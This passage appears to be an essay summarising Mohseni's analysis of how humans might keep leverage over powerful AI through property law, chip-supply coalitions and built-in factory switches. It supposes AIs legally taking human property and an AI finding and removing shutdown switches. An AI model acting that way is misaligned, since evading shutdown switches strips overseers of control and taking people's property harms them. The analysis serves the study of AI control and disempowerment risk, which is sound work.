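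AIs could respect one another's property rights but not those of humans. European settlers in America relied on property law among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there, and this didn't make deeds in Boston worthless. If AIs had enough influence to change the law, they could do the same to humans legally.

Mohseni asks who would enforce the law once people had no leverage. Another AI could do it, but then people would depend on whether that AI cared about them. Engineers could build respect for the law into every AI, but that would be a form of alignment. Either way, people would still need AIs that care about them or at least about keeping the rules. The law might make alignment easier, since "don't take what belongs to someone else" is simpler to teach than everything people value. But that rule wouldn't stop an AI from outbidding people for resources.

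### Control of chips and data centres

A group that controls something AI can't get elsewhere could demand good terms while that remained true. The most advanced chips are the obvious candidate, because so few companies can make them.

How much humans could bargain for depends heavily on whether the suppliers compete. Suppose ten countries could each supply an AI with chips, and each would get 20 if it had no deal. One asks for 60, another offers 59, a third offers 58, and so on until the price reaches 20. At that price, none of the countries gains anything from the AI's dependence on chips, even if that dependence is complete. If all ten refused to sell for less than 60, they could get that price. But each would be tempted to make a private deal, so the coalition would need a way to catch cheats.

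Even a successful coalition protects only its own members at first. In one of Mohseni's calculations, 5% of the population controls what the AI needs. This group stays above its baseline without any alignment until the AI's independence passes 0.92. The other 95% need an alignment of 0.81 to do the same when independence is only 0.5. The gap arises because he assumes that the majority has less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict. If the majority matched the 5% in both respects, it would need no alignment at that level of independence. The assumptions seem reasonable, since most people would be easy to replace and couldn't threaten to withhold anything important.

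People could therefore be better off on average while most were worse off. The same problem would arise if AI never had goals of its own and only did what its owners asked. The owners would then be the stronger party, and everyone else would depend on how much the owners cared about them.

People also can't bargain by withholding chips once the AI can make its own. They might still be able to disable the factories, perhaps with switches built in earlier, but only if the AI hadn't found and removed the switches. Mohseni thinks an agreement to bind a future AI is most likely to work if people make it while they can still halt the transition, because later they would be negotiating with a stronger party. He adds that the agreement would have to hold against an AI that might outthink whoever enforced it.

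Fearon's work on war suggests that a growing power can sometimes avoid being attacked by giving up part of its new strength. Similarly, an AI developer, or an AI that wanted people to trust it, could leave an essential step in chip-making to humans even after machines could do it more cheaply. AI would then still depend on people, and people could check whether the step still needed them. But this would cost money every year, and any country that automated the step would gain an advantage over those that didn't.

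People who ran a step that AI still needed could ask for high wages, or insist on an income and a vote for everybody else. A retired teacher in Lisbon has nothing to withhold from an AI, but she has a vote, and for now her government can tell chip companies what to do.
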